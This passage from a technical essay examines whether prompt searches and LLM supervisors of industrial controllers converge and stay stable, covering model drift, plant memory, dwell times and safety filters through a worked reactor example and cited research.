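Lei and Cooper then added the points to the prompt one by one. A Gaussian process, a conventional statistical model, became steadily more confident and ended in the same state whatever the order. The LLMs' confidence fell before it recovered. The order affected when confidence was lowest and could also change the final predictions. Two engineers who list the same ten reactor trials in different orders may therefore get different proposals for the eleventh.

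These effects carried over to optimisation. On a standard test function, a search using GPT-4o's predictions, made one at a time, beat a search using a Gaussian process. When Lei and Cooper moved the function's best points, the advantage disappeared, probably because GPT-4o's predictions had relied on prior knowledge of the original function. They asked for answers without step-by-step reasoning, and most of the tasks had no noise, so it is uncertain how large these effects would be in a current reasoning model on a real plant.

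A long prompt can itself reduce the quality of an LLM's output. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classifies this as a separate type of drift, alongside unannounced updates by a provider. An engineer can limit the loss by showing the LLM a table of fixed size, as Lee and colleagues did.

### What change does to the proofs

Lee and colleagues' bound on the chance of failure after t rounds, (1 − p)^t, can still hold when the model changes, provided the chance of reaching a best setting stays above some fixed positive number p in every round. If that chance can shrink towards zero, the search may never reach a best setting, even though success is possible in every round.

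Suppose the chance of finding the best setting is 1/4 in the first round, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third, and so on. The chance of never finding it is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16) … = 1/2

Half of all such searches would never succeed. A search could behave this way if its prompt gains a row every round. The prompt never returns to an earlier state, so there is no finite list of tables from which to take the smallest chance of success.

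Stored scores can also become outdated, and the cause depends on what the search is tuning. If it is tuning the reactor's temperature target, the LLM only proposes values and the score measures the plant's performance. The score for 60 degrees stays valid when the LLM changes, but not when the plant wears. If the search is tuning the wording of the supervisor's prompt, the score measures the LLM's behaviour, so an update to the LLM can make every stored score wrong at once.

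Suppose the leading prompt has a stored score of 0.95, but its true performance drops to 0.80 after a model update. The LLM then proposes a prompt whose true performance is 0.90. The selector compares 0.90 with the stored 0.95 and rejects the better prompt. With 100 test examples, the new prompt would score above 0.95 only about 2% of the time, so the old leader could remain for a long time. The theorem that the best stored score never falls still holds, but that score no longer matches the prompt's true performance.

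POLCA's averages recover from this slowly. If the leader averaged 0.95 over 100 tests before the update and averages 0.80 afterwards, its overall average takes 50 more tests to fall to 0.90. Dropping old results would speed this up but make the averages noisier.

Re-testing everything in each step keeps the scores up to date only if the step finishes before the model next changes. With hour-long reactor trials, the 2,320 runs that limit the loss to 0.2 take 97 days. At the average rate Chauvin and colleagues observed, the chance of at least one change during that step is about 20%.

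### What an engineer can hold fixed

Many providers let customers request a fixed version of a model by name, which is called pinning. Pinning stops an ordinary upgrade from replacing the model, but it does not prevent other changes. Facchini compared the documents of six companies and found that Anthropic made the firmest promise about pinned versions, but even that promise does not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. OpenAI states that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output. No contract that Facchini read guaranteed a stable model, and the longest notice period in any provider's documentation was six months, while an industrial plant may need the same controller for years.

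An engineer who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on local machines does not depend on a provider's decisions. The software and hardware must also stay the same, because both can shift a model's outputs, according to Chauvin and colleagues. The 34 suspected changes they report suggest that renting an open-weight model from a hosting company does not offer the same protection.

Deterministic serving is meant to stop other users' traffic from changing a model's output. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for running LLMs, does this with methods from Thinking Machines Lab. Suiche describes a trade-off between identical results and speed. In a plant that needs one decision a minute, some loss of speed is probably worth accepting, because an engineer can then reproduce a failure exactly and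 study it.

If the weights are fixed, serving is deterministic and the sampling temperature is zero, each test case always gives the same result, so a stored result stays correct. But that result applies only to exactly the same prompt. Changing a sensor reading from 60.0 to 60.1 makes a new prompt, which may get a different answer. A perfect record on the stored cases can therefore be due to a lucky choice of cases.

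The proposer should remain random. At temperature zero with deterministic serving, an LLM given the same table after a failed round would repeat the failed proposal every time, and an elitist search would make no further progress.

An engineer who has to use a provider's servers can check cheaply for changes to the model with Chauvin and colleagues' method. At GPT-4.1's prices, sending one letter every hour costs about 14 cents a year, and in their tests the method could detect a single step of further training. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, return the probabilities it needs. The method also does not show whether a change has made the supervisor less safe, so after detecting one the engineer would have to discard the stored scores and test the prompts again.

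## A physical system with memory

With a fixed model and deterministic serving, an LLM always gives the same answer to a given prompt. The prompt's score may still vary, because it also depends on the plant's condition at the start of the trial, which earlier trials have partly shaped. Control engineers say that such a plant has memory.

### What the Markov assumption requires

A process is a Markov chain if its present state contains everything from the past that affects what happens next. If s(t) is the state in round t, then

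P( s(t+1) | s(t), s(t−1), …, s(0) ) = P( s(t+1) | s(t) )

where the vertical bar means "given". Whether this holds depends on what the engineer counts as the state. With a constant target, the reactor's temperature satisfies it, because the next temperature depends only on the present one.

In the convergence theorem of Lee and colleagues, the state is the table of past settings in the prompt, and the reward is a fixed function of the setting. This is a fair simplification for radio power, since a signal measured now depends little on the power used a minute ago. In the reactor, however, the next score also depends on the temperature at the start of the trial. The reactor could be at 60 or 70 degrees with the same table in the prompt, so the table alone does not determine the probabilities of the next table, and the proof no longer applies.

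### How the wrong prompt wins

A trial's error is the reactor's distance from 60 degrees when the trial ends. After a long run of Prompt B (target 70), the reactor is at 70 degrees. One minute of Prompt A (target 60) brings it to 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 60 = 69, so A's error is 9. After a long run of A, the reactor is at 60. One minute of B brings it to 61, so B's error is 1. An elitist selector comparing these two errors keeps B.

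This example has no noise, so repeating both trials from the same starting temperatures gives 9 and 1 every time, and averaging the results does not help.

The mistake is also hard to undo. Under B, the reactor returns to 70 degrees. From there, a one-minute trial can beat the recorded cost of 1 only if its target is between −40 and −20 degrees, so the selector will reject every sensible target.

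Alternating the prompts every minute gives a fairer comparison. The temperature ends up at about 64.7 degrees after each minute of A and 65.3 after each minute of B. A does better by only about half a degree, although the two settled temperatures are ten degrees apart. A little sensor noise could hide the half-degree difference.

### Waiting for the plant to settle

The obvious remedy is to run each prompt until the effect of the previous one has faded. Since 0.9^22 is about 0.098, a trial of 22 minutes cuts the carry-over to below 10%. Starting from 70, A then ends at 61.0 degrees, and starting from 60, B ends at 69.0. The costs are 1 and 9, so A and B are now ranked correctly.

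Only 65 of these 22-minute trials fit in a day, compared with 1,440 one-minute trials. If A has a 1 in 100 chance of appearing in each round, it takes 299 rounds to have a 95% chance of finding it. Those rounds take about five hours at one minute each and more than four and a half days at 22 minutes each.

Longer trials also expose the reactor to bad settings for longer. In a one-minute trial of B starting at 60 degrees, the temperature never goes above 61. In a 22-minute trial, it passes the safety limit of 65 in the seventh minute and stays above it for the remaining 15 minutes. After a switch back to A, the reactor takes about six more minutes to cool below the limit. B's cost also first exceeds A's in the seventh minute, so in this example B must break the limit before the two prompts can be ranked correctly.

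An engineer who knows the reactor's equation has a way out. The temperatures at the start and end of a one-minute trial give the temperature at which the reactor would eventually settle:

(end − 0.9 × start) / 0.1

For B starting at 60, this is (61 − 54) / 0.1 = 70. Because the formula divides by 0.1, an error of 0.1 degrees in the final reading shifts the answer by a whole degree. The formula also requires a model of the plant, and the lack of one was a main reason for using an LLM.

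Statisticians have studied this problem in switchback experiments, which repeatedly turn an intervention on and off for a whole system. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) analyses systems in which the influence of the past fades at a steady rate, as it does in the reactor. With standard designs, the error shrinks as T^(−1/3), where T is the length of the experiment, so reducing it tenfold takes 1,000 times as long, compared with 100 times if effects did not carry over between periods. Discarding the data from a "burn-in" period after each switch nearly restores the faster rate.

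Burn-in requires some idea of how long the carry-over lasts. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) gives a procedure for estimating this. According to the paper, hour-long periods waste most of the data if the carry-over lasts a minute, and when the carry-over lasts about as long as the experiment, the results are usually too variable to support any conclusion. Permanent heat damage to a catalyst is an example of such long carry-over, because no waiting period removes the effect of an earlier trial at 70 degrees.

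### Adding the plant to the state

A defender of the convergence proof can reply that the engineer defined the state too narrowly. If the state includes the plant's condition, the history of prompts and settings, and the model version, the next state again depends only on the present one.

This reply is correct, because any process becomes Markov once its state contains enough of its past. For example, if the heater responds to each target five minutes late, adding the last five targets to the state is enough. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the same technique in machine learning, where the state becomes the current distribution of the data.

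The larger state, however, makes convergence harder to guarantee. By the formula of Lee and colleagues, a table of five three-digit settings already has about 10^61 possible token strings, most of them nonsense. Adding five past targets, each a whole number of degrees from 50 to 80, multiplies this by about 29 million. The proof works for any finite number of states, but its guarantee depends on the worst state, which is usually worse when there are more states. Temperature is also continuous, which makes the number of states infinite, and then there may be no smallest positive chance of success, which the proof relies on.

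*Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty. Some learning algorithms keep a fading record of past states, and adding this record to a finite chain gives the chain uncountably many states. The reactor's temperature is also a fading record, in this case of past targets. Rounding it to a tenth of a degree makes the number of states finite again, but two reactors that both read 60.0 can behave slightly differently, so the Markov property holds only approximately.

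A real plant can also enter states that no later proposal can repair, such as one in which the catalyst is ruined. The chance of reaching a good result from such a state is zero, but the proof requires a positive chance from every state.

Sensors also capture only part of the state. They measure temperature at a few points and provide little information about the condition of the catalyst or the heat stored in the vessel walls. The Markov equation may hold for the full state, but an engineer who cannot observe all of it cannot tell which trials began under the same conditions.

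Finally, a prompt's score now also depends on the reactor's starting state. Suppose the reactor starts cold, at 50 degrees. After six minutes, B has brought it to 59.4 and A only to 54.7, so B is better over those six minutes, although A is better later. "The best prompt" therefore has no single meaning. An engineer could look for the best rule for choosing a prompt in each state, which is a much larger problem, or for the prompt with the best long-run average score. The average gives one number per prompt, but measuring it again requires long trials.

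### When the optimiser changes its own data

Machine-learning researchers call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the data that arrive next. A bank's credit model, for example, leads applicants to change how they use their cards. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) added memory to this theory. In one of its models, the new data are a mixture of the old data and the response to the current predictor. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, this has the same form as the reactor's equation.

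They give an example in which memory destroys convergence. A program always predicts that the next outcome will equal the last one, and the outcome responds to the prediction:

next outcome = 1 + ε × last outcome + ε × prediction

When ε = 0.6, the predictions settle at 2.5 without the middle term, but with it each change in the prediction is 1.2 times the previous one, so the predictions never settle. Waiting between updates does not help here, because raising the prediction by one unit and holding it there eventually raises the outcome by 1.5 units.

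Brown and colleagues also prove that retraining in every round, without waiting, converges if

ε < 1 / (1 + β/γ)

Here ε bounds how strongly the next data depend on both the previous data and the current predictor, β is the smoothness constant of the loss, and γ is its minimum curvature. Since β is never smaller than γ, the theorem's limit on ε is at most 1/2. In the reactor, nine tenths of any temperature difference remains after a minute, so ε is at least 0.9 and the theorem does not apply, even though the reactor is stable. The theorem is also about an algorithm that finds the exact minimum of the loss on the latest data, which an LLM proposer does not do.

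In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) remove all conditions on how the data respond, and allow the response to depend on the whole history. Their theorem covers "no-regret" algorithms, whose average loss ends up no worse than that of the best single choice in hindsight. Such an algorithm produces a sequence of models that is stable on average, meaning that no fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data that arose.

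This result holds only "on the data that arose", which limits what it means for control. Suppose a reactor should run at 60 degrees, and its inner controller uses a program's temperature prediction as the target. If the program predicts 70, the reactor settles at 70. The prediction is perfect, and so stable in this sense, but the reactor is ten degrees too hot. Farina and Perdomo point out that in the worst cases a stable solution has the highest possible loss. An engineer would also have to show that the LLM is a no-regret algorithm, and prompting it with past scores does not establish that.

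One of their examples does suggest a practical remedy. The outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most one half, and 0 otherwise. A program that copies the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever. If it instead predicts the average of all past outcomes, its predictions approach one half, because each new outcome moves the average less than the one before.

### Two timescales

Stochastic approximation also relies on shrinking steps, and some of its theorems allow for memory. Mahadevan and colleagues consider two sets of numbers that change together, one quickly and one slowly, under noise from a Markov chain, and prove that both converge with probability one. Applied to a supervised plant, this would most naturally mean that the plant settles quickly while the search adjusts its target slowly.

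| Condition | When the LLM tunes the reactor's target | When the LLM rewrites a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Updates change gradually as the numbers change | The reactor meets this. For the LLM, an engineer can test a sample of cases but cannot exclude a jump between them. | Text is not a set of numbers, so the condition has no direct meaning. |
| Both step sizes shrink to zero, the slow one faster | A program outside the LLM can shrink the changes in the target, but the reactor always closes a tenth of the gap per minute. | An edit has no step size. |
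| The noise has one long-run distribution | Hard to check when parts of the plant are hidden or wear out. | Equally hard, and a model update can change the distribution. |
| With the slow numbers fixed, the fast ones settle at one point | True of the invented reactor. On a real one, an engineer can test it by holding several targets constant. | The plant can be tested in the same way for each target a prompt produces. |
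| The slow search has one resting point, which it reaches from anywhere | An engineer could sample the LLM's proposals at many targets and see whether they point the same way on average. | Nobody can test every wording. |

The invented supervisor can also change the target faster than the reactor can follow. It can set a new target every minute, but the reactor takes 22 minutes to come close to one.

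This theorem assumes that the noise does not depend on the search, but a reactor's temperature depends on the targets the search has tried. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) gives a two-timescale result that allows this dependence. Among other things, the result requires that the fast numbers eventually stay in a region from which they are drawn to a resting point. An engineer would have to establish this separately for the plant.

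Mahadevan and colleagues report that a 2025 paper's proof of the same convergence result is faulty because it assumes that a process with a bounded average size must itself stay bounded. Their counterexample is a quantity that equals √n at step n with probability 1/n and is otherwise zero. At step 10,000, for example, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being 100. Its average square is always 1, but if the steps are independent, it exceeds every limit infinitely many times. A plant whose temperature error behaved like this would be unsafe even though its average error would look good.

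### Simulated travellers who keep changing routes

Road traffic has this kind of feedback, since a route that was fast yesterday is slow today if everyone switches to it. Sun and Li (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, simulated 50 days of commuting on three standard test networks. The smallest had four road links and the largest, based on Sioux Falls, had 76. For each pair of origin and destination, one LLM agent (DeepSeek-V3.1 at a sampling temperature of 0.2) represented all the travellers. Each day, the agent received the travel times on the available routes and revised the share of travellers using each.

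The benchmark was an equilibrium in which no traveller could save time by switching. When the LLM chose the new shares itself, traffic was still swinging strongly after 50 days in five of six cases (two prompting methods on three networks). In the sixth, on the Sioux Falls network, the gap to equilibrium quickly fell to about 0.02 and stayed there.

Sun and Li then had the LLM only name the routes that deserved more traffic, while an ordinary program moved the shares towards those routes by a step of 1/(3 + t) on day t. All three networks came close to equilibrium, with negligible fluctuations after about ten days. A conventional algorithm that used the same steps but always shifted traffic towards the fastest route did about as well. In this task, the stability therefore seems to come from the shrinking step rather than from the LLM's choice of routes. Sun and Li call their step rule a heuristic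 and do not claim that it guarantees convergence.

### Simulated drivers who create jams

Qi and Guan (2026), in *Sustained Heterogeneity*, put LLMs in control of individual cars in a simulation of 22 cars on a circular road 230 metres long. The setup copied a 2008 experiment in which human drivers produced traffic jams without any obstacle. Every half second, an LLM (GLM-4-Flash) received its car's speed, the gap to the car in front, the relative speed of the two cars and the last five seconds of these values. It then output a change in speed, which conventional software overrode when there was a risk of collision.

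Stop-and-go waves formed. Over three runs of 300 seconds, the average speed was 5.44 metres per second and the standard deviation of speed was 2.12. When every car used a conventional controller, the average was 7.81 and the standard deviation was below 0.001.

The LLMs' written reasoning was mostly sensible and focused on safety. In one case, three cars were in nearly the same situation, with gaps of 5.0 to 5.5 metres. Two LLMs slowed their cars by 0.1 metres per second, while the third, whose car had the smallest gap, sped up by 0.5. Differences like this closed gaps until cars had to brake hard, and the braking spread backwards around the ring.

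The more crowded the road, the fewer LLM drivers it took to cause a jam. With 22 cars on the road, the threshold was about 23% LLM drivers, or five cars. With 18 cars it was 50%, and with 14 it was 79%. With ten, traffic flowed freely even when LLMs drove every car. With five LLM cars out of 22, traffic jammed in six runs and flowed freely in the other five. An engineer who tested that configuration twice would have had about a one in five chance of seeing no jam.

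Qi and Guan tested other explanations by adding random noise, delays or varied settings to conventional controllers. None of these produced a standard deviation above 0.37. Lowering the LLMs' sampling temperature from 0.6 to 0.1 reduced their standard deviation only to 1.97, and Qi and Guan conclude that sampling noise is not the cause. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because they also trace the first differences between cars to random sampling. These tests also don't rule out a simpler explanation, that the LLM's typical reaction to a changing gap may be too strong or too late, which can make a line of cars unstable under any controller. They did not run the most direct test, which would give all the LLM cars one shared target speed, and they used only one model, with prompts in Chinese.

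The experiment is good evidence that tests of a single LLM controller can miss a failure that appears when several act on the same physical system. It is weaker evidence about LLM supervisors, because these LLMs chose speeds directly, twice a second. Qi and Guan expect less trouble from an LLM that only sets the parameters of a conventional controller, since the controller would smooth out the LLM's changes, but they have not compared the two arrangements.

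## Stability when a language model supervises a controller

A plant can stay within known limits even if the prompt search never settles, as the reactor does when every target lies between 50 and 80 degrees. A proof of boundedness concerns the plant and its inner controller, which engineers understand far better than the LLM that supervises them. It limits how far the LLM's changing outputs can push the plant, but does not show that the LLM will find a good setting.

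### The supervisor as a faulty network

Du and Chan outline such an argument for a slow LLM supervisor and a fast inner controller. At each call, the LLM reads measurements, logs and goals, and returns parameters for the inner controller. A parameter can be a target, a limit, a gain (how strongly the controller reacts to an error) or a choice between several controllers.

Their model treats most of the LLM's weaknesses as faults in a communication network, which control engineers already know how to analyse:

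- Delay: the LLM takes time to answer, so its parameters rely on old measurements.
- Dropped calls: if a call fails or times out, the previous parameters stay in force.
- Quantised outputs: the LLM writes tokens, so it can output only certain values, such as whole degrees.

A hallucination, a plausible but wrong answer, overwrites the parameter's old value, whereas a dropped call leaves it in place. Du and Chan therefore model hallucinations separately. They write the LLM's parameter as θ = θ* + δ, where θ* is the ideal value and δ is the LLM's error, and treat δ as a disturbance acting on the plant.

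Delay can also make the system unstable. Suppose the LLM lowers the reactor's target by 12 degrees for every degree the temperature is above 60, and raises it by 12 for every degree below. With a current reading, an error of 1 degree becomes −0.3 degrees after a minute and soon disappears. With a reading that is one minute old, the temperature swings above and below 60, and the swings grow about tenfold every 25 minutes.

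### From a bounded error to a bounded temperature

Let x(t) be the plant's distance from its resting point at time t, and d the disturbance. The plant is input-to-state stable if

|x(t)| ≤ β( |x(0)|, t ) + γ( largest |d| so far )

The function β grows with the starting distance and decays to zero over time. The function γ grows with the size of the disturbance and is zero when there is none.

For the reactor, let the right target be 60 degrees and the LLM's target 60 + d. Each minute, the temperature's distance from 60 becomes 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times d. Repeating this for t minutes gives

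|distance| ≤ 0.9^t · |starting distance| + largest |d|

A target error that never exceeds 5 degrees shifts the reactor's temperature by at most 5 degrees in the long run. A reactor that starts at 60 degrees never goes above 65, and one that starts at 50 is within 6 degrees of 60 after 22 minutes. If the error can reach 10 degrees, the same bound allows a temperature of 70 degrees, which is unsafe.

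The inner loop must be stable before a language model supervises it. In the self-heating reactor, where x(next) = 1.1x − 0.1u, a target wrong by 0.1 degrees for one minute leaves the temperature about 125 degrees off after 100 minutes, even if every other target is exactly right.

Du and Chan generalise the argument. If the inner loop is input-to-state stable with ideal parameters, and the controller's output changes at most in proportion to the parameter error, then a bounded LLM error has a bounded effect on the plant. The bound grows with the LLM's error and with the time between calls. They present this as a template because an engineer still has to show that each condition holds for a particular plant.

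### How often the error is large

The condition on the LLM's error is the hardest to meet. Du and Chan assume only that large errors are improbable:

P( |δ| > ε ) ≤ p(ε)

Suppose each call has a 0.1% chance of a target error above 5 degrees. A supervisor that makes one call a minute makes 1,440 a day. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such error in a day is 1 − 0.999^1440, or about 76%. Reducing this chance to 5% would require an error rate of about 1 in 28,000 calls. Keeping it to 5% over a whole year would require a rate of about 1 in 10 million.

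One large error may do little harm, because the reactor responds slowly. Starting from 60, only a target above 110 would take it past 65 in a single minute. A target of 70 would have to stay in force for seven minutes to do the same. If errors were independent, the chance that seven given calls in a row all go wrong would be 10^−21, but independence is unlikely because prompts a minute apart are nearly identical. A faulty sensor reading that causes one error will probably cause another. Dropped calls can also prolong an error, because if the LLM sets a target of 70 and the connection then fails, the target stays at 70.

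Du and Chan concede that the LLM's error is "not yet a bounded disturbance". An LLM can be confident and wrong, so an engineer cannot infer its error rate from its output probabilities. They suggest conformal prediction, a statistical method, as one way to obtain a bound. For a simple temperature target, a separate program can impose the bound by clipping the target to between 55 and 65.

Clipping is not enough to guarantee stability when the LLM chooses between controllers. The choice has no numerical size, so "a small error" has no clear meaning, and the condition that the output changes in proportion to the error cannot be applied.

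### Two stable controllers that fail together

Switching between controllers can destabilise a plant even when every controller on the list is stable. Suppose an invented plant has a temperature error and a pressure error. Each minute, Controller A makes the new temperature error twice the old pressure error and sets the pressure error to zero. Controller B does the reverse. With temperature first and pressure second, their matrices are

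A = [[0, 2], [0, 0]] and B = [[0, 0], [2, 0]]

Controllers A and B each bring the pressure and temperature errors to zero within two minutes when run alone, so an engineer who tested them separately would find nothing wrong. But the error grows if the LLM switches between them every minute. Starting with a pressure error of 1, A turns this into a temperature error of 2, B turns that into a pressure error of 4, and A turns that into a temperature error of 8. After ten minutes the error is 1,024.

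The usual remedy is a minimum dwell time, a rule that keeps each controller running for a set period before the next switch. Two minutes is enough here. Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, give a general formula. They assume that after t steps under any one controller, the plant's distance from its resting point is at most κρ^t times the starting distance, plus a constant for disturbances. The factor κ is at least 1 and allows for an initial overshoot, while ρ is below 1 and describes the decay that follows. A period of τ steps shrinks the distance overall if κρ^τ is below 1, which means

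τ > ln κ / ln(1/ρ)

In their example, κ is 5.2 and ρ is 0.78. The formula gives 6.6, so each controller must run for at least seven steps. A filter ignores any request to switch before then.

Their supervisor is a conventional learning algorithm, but the proof of boundedness holds for any sequence of requests, so it would also cover an LLM supervisor. *Robust Data-Driven Output-Feedback Reference Governor with Quantified Model Uncertainty* (2026) similarly allows the requested target to vary arbitrarily, because its proof concerns only the target that a separate program applies.

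The guaranteed bound can be very loose. With κ = 5.2 and ρ = 0.78, seven steps shrink the distance by only about 9%. For disturbances of at most 0.2 and a start at zero, Nakamura and colleagues' formula gives an upper bound of about 289 on the distance. Raising the dwell time to 15 steps lowers the bound to about 33, so an engineer may want to use a dwell time much longer than the minimum.

In one simulation, the costs were chosen to encourage switching between two controllers that are unstable when alternated, and the plant's state grew much larger without the filter than with it. In another simulation, where the costs changed randomly, the method performed about as well without the filter. An engineer who ran only the second kind of test could have concluded that the filter was unnecessary.

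A dwell time also delays good decisions. If the LLM picks the wrong controller, the plant has to run with it for the full period, so an emergency shutdown must be able to bypass the filter. The theorem applies only to a fixed list of stable controllers with known κ and ρ. If the LLM writes a new controller during operation, somebody has to analyse it before the theorem applies.

The reactor stays bounded without a dwell time when only its target changes, but it may never reach any of its targets. *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement* (2026) therefore requires a planner to wait between changes for at least as long as the layer below takes to settle. For the reactor, that wait could be 22 minutes.

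### Adaptation, delay and switching together

An LLM supervisor can respond late, adjust parameters and switch controllers all at once. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, prove a condition that covers all three. They use a Lyapunov function V that shrinks at a rate a while nothing changes. Leaving out some terms for larger redesigns of the controller, the plant is stable if

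a − L·r − b·D − (ln ν)/τ > 0

Here r is the speed at which the agent adjusts parameters, D is the total delay, and τ is the average time between switches. V can grow by a factor of up to ν at each switch. L and b describe how sensitive the plant is to adjustment and delay. Faster adjustment therefore leaves less room for delay or switching.

In their simulated example, a is 0.609, L is 0.8, b is 2.5 and ν is 2.2, with time in seconds. With slow adjustment (r = 0.15), a delay of 0.03 seconds and four seconds between switches, the margin is

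0.609 − 0.120 − 0.075 − 0.197 = 0.217

and the plant settled. With r = 3.5, a delay of 0.2 seconds and 0.4 seconds between switches, the margin was −4.662 and the plant diverged.

Even without adjustment or switching, a delay of 0.24 seconds would use up this plant's whole margin. An LLM that took two seconds to answer would take about eight times that long, and D includes the agent's reasoning time. A plant that fails the condition is not necessarily unstable, and a slower plant would tolerate longer delays.

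With no adjustment or delay, the formula requires 1.30 seconds between switches. The simulated limit was close, but the paper gives it as about 1.2 seconds in one place and about 1.35 in another. If 1.35 is right, some switching speeds that satisfied the formula were unstable. This is possible because Eslami and Yu estimated the constants from the matrices of the two controllers and did not prove that the theorem's conditions hold with those values. The simulation used a simple switching rule in place of an LLM, and they acknowledge that the constants may be hard to verify for an LLM.

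Hysteresis, the use of separate thresholds for switching in each direction, can enforce a dwell time without a timer. Suppose a cooling controller takes over at 62 degrees and a heating controller at 58. If the temperature can change by at most half a degree a minute, switches are at least eight minutes apart. This works because temperature cannot jump. An LLM's output can reverse from one call to the next, so the thresholds have to apply to a physical measurement.

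### What survives in each role

Du and Chan classify methods by the LLM's role as design-time, supervisory or LLM-dominant. In the work they surveyed, guarantees were weaker the closer the LLM was to the fast control loop.

In design-time methods, the LLM works offline and conventional software verifies the result before it reaches the plant, so the classical guarantees apply in full. *From Natural Language to Certified H-infinity Controllers* (2025) describes a system in which an LLM revises the specifications and a conventional algorithm calculates a controller from them. One test plant was unstable without control, and every controller in the reported series stabilised it. However, the overshoot fell only from 93.9% to 58.3% over three revisions by GPT-5 and was still above its limit. The stability came from the algorithm, and the LLM could improve performance only as far as the algorithm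 and the plant allowed.

In supervisory methods, the LLM sets parameters during operation, and the inner loop remains stable provided that conditions like those above hold. In *LLM-Steered Power Allocation for Parallel QPSK-AWGN Channels* (2026), an LLM turns written policies into weights for sharing power between radio channels. A conventional algorithm calculates the powers and keeps them within the limit whatever the LLM outputs. If a call to the LLM fails, the last valid weights stay in force. The method does not guarantee that the weights match what the operator wanted.

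Du and Chan also count SayCan, a robot planner, as supervisory. It checks an LLM's plans against a learned estimate of which actions are feasible. That estimate can be wrong, so the category includes systems with much weaker safeguards than a mathematical limit.

In LLM-dominant methods, the LLM chooses the actions, and the evidence for stability is mostly experimental. *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) compares several such controllers. Those that relied on the prompt alone were the "most stable", while those that also received predictions adapted more when the objective changed. "Stable" here means that performance varied little with the prompt and the operating conditions, which does not establish that the plant stays bounded.

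### Proofs with an LLM in the loop

Some papers offer guarantees for systems with an LLM in the loop, but these guarantees are different from input-to-state stability or narrower than it. *InstructMPC* (2025) uses an LLM to supply predictions to a conventional controller and proves a performance result, but only for linear plants. *LLMs-guided adaptive compensator* (2025) claims stability only within a region defined by the size of the error.

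Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UAVGENT*, do prove input-to-state stability for a system with an LLM supervisor. A person gives a group of drones an instruction, such as following three cars in a grid. At regular intervals, the LLM compares the formation with the instruction and corrects the reference positions if necessary. Between these checks, each drone's inner controller uses the positions of its neighbours to stay in formation. If t is the time since the last check, the formation error satisfies

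error(t) ≤ e^(−λt) · error(0) + (w/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))

The rate λ depends on which drones and cars are within sensing range of each other, and w is a limit on disturbances such as wind.

Suppose λ is 0.5 per second and w is 0.2 metres per second. The error then shrinks towards at most 0.4 metres between checks. When the LLM moves the reference, the error can jump by the size of that move. If every check moves the reference by up to 10 metres and the drones keep the same neighbours, applying the formula repeatedly gives a long-run error bound of about 10.5 metres with checks ten seconds apart. With checks every second, the bound is about 25.8 metres. More frequent supervision can therefore weaken the guarantee, because the drones have less time to recover between moves.

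The theorem assumes that the drones keep the same neighbours and the same intended relative positions between checks. In the paper's car chase, the three cars separate and the drones have to regroup, which breaks these assumptions. The drones coped in simulation, so the evidence for that part of the chase is experimental. The theorem can be extended to longer missions if the user's intent stays consistent. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey, is similarly cautious about systems that combine LLMs with conventional controllers, which it says do not yet guarantee robust operation over long periods.

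The formula measures distance from the LLM's reference, which may differ from what the person meant. Zhang and colleagues address this in a separate result that assumes a fixed limit on the difference. In the invented example, with checks ten seconds apart and a tolerance of one metre, the LLM's reference could be wrong by at most about 0.6 metres. The proof assumes that limit, so an engineer would have to establish it separately for the LLM and the instructions it will receive.

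## Limits enforced outside the model

Stability proofs for a plant supervised by an LLM need a limit on the LLM's error, which engineers usually have to assume. Engineers can instead keep the plant out of unsafe states with a safety filter, a separate program placed between the LLM and the plant. The filter predicts the effect of each proposed command and changes or rejects any command that would break a safety limit.

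*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides a filter into three parts, none of which needs an LLM. A monitor rates the risk of the proposed command, a fallback policy supplies a safe alternative, and an intervention rule determines when to use it.

### A margin that shrinks slowly

Many filters use a control barrier function, h(x), which measures the plant's margin to its limit. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on the boundary and negative outside. Suppose the state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command. Then h is a control barrier function if, at every safe state, some command satisfies

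L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) · u ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes. L_f h comes from the plant's own motion, and L_g h · u comes from the command. The function α is zero when the margin is zero and grows with it, so the margin may shrink quickly far from the limit, slowly near it, and not at all on the boundary. Du and Chan give the usual filter, which takes the commands that satisfy the inequality and picks the one closest to the proposed command.

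The reactor takes one step a minute, so its rule compares the margin now with the margin a minute later:

h(next) ≥ (1 − α) · h(now)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) uses the same form for a robot that handles batteries.

Earlier examples put the reactor's safety limit at 65 degrees. Suppose now that it is 80 degrees and that the margin may shrink by at most a fifth per minute (α = 0.2). The reactor is at 78 degrees, and the LLM proposes a target of 95. The filter works as follows:

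1. The margin is 80 − 78 = 2 degrees.
2. It may shrink to 1.6 degrees, so the next temperature can be at most 78.4.
3. The plant model gives the next temperature as 0.9 × 78 + 0.1u, or 70.2 + 0.1u.
4. This stays within 78.4 if u is at most 82, so the filter cuts the target from 95 to 82.

Without the filter, the reactor would reach 79.7 degrees after one minute and 81.2 after two. The filter would leave a proposed target of 60 unchanged. By the same calculation, the highest permitted target at any temperature x is 160 − x.

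The safety proof is that a margin that starts at 2 degrees is at least 2 × 0.8^t degrees after t minutes, which is always positive. The proof does not depend on how the LLM chose its proposals, so it holds even with bad prompts, hallucinated targets, unannounced model updates or a prompt search that never converges.

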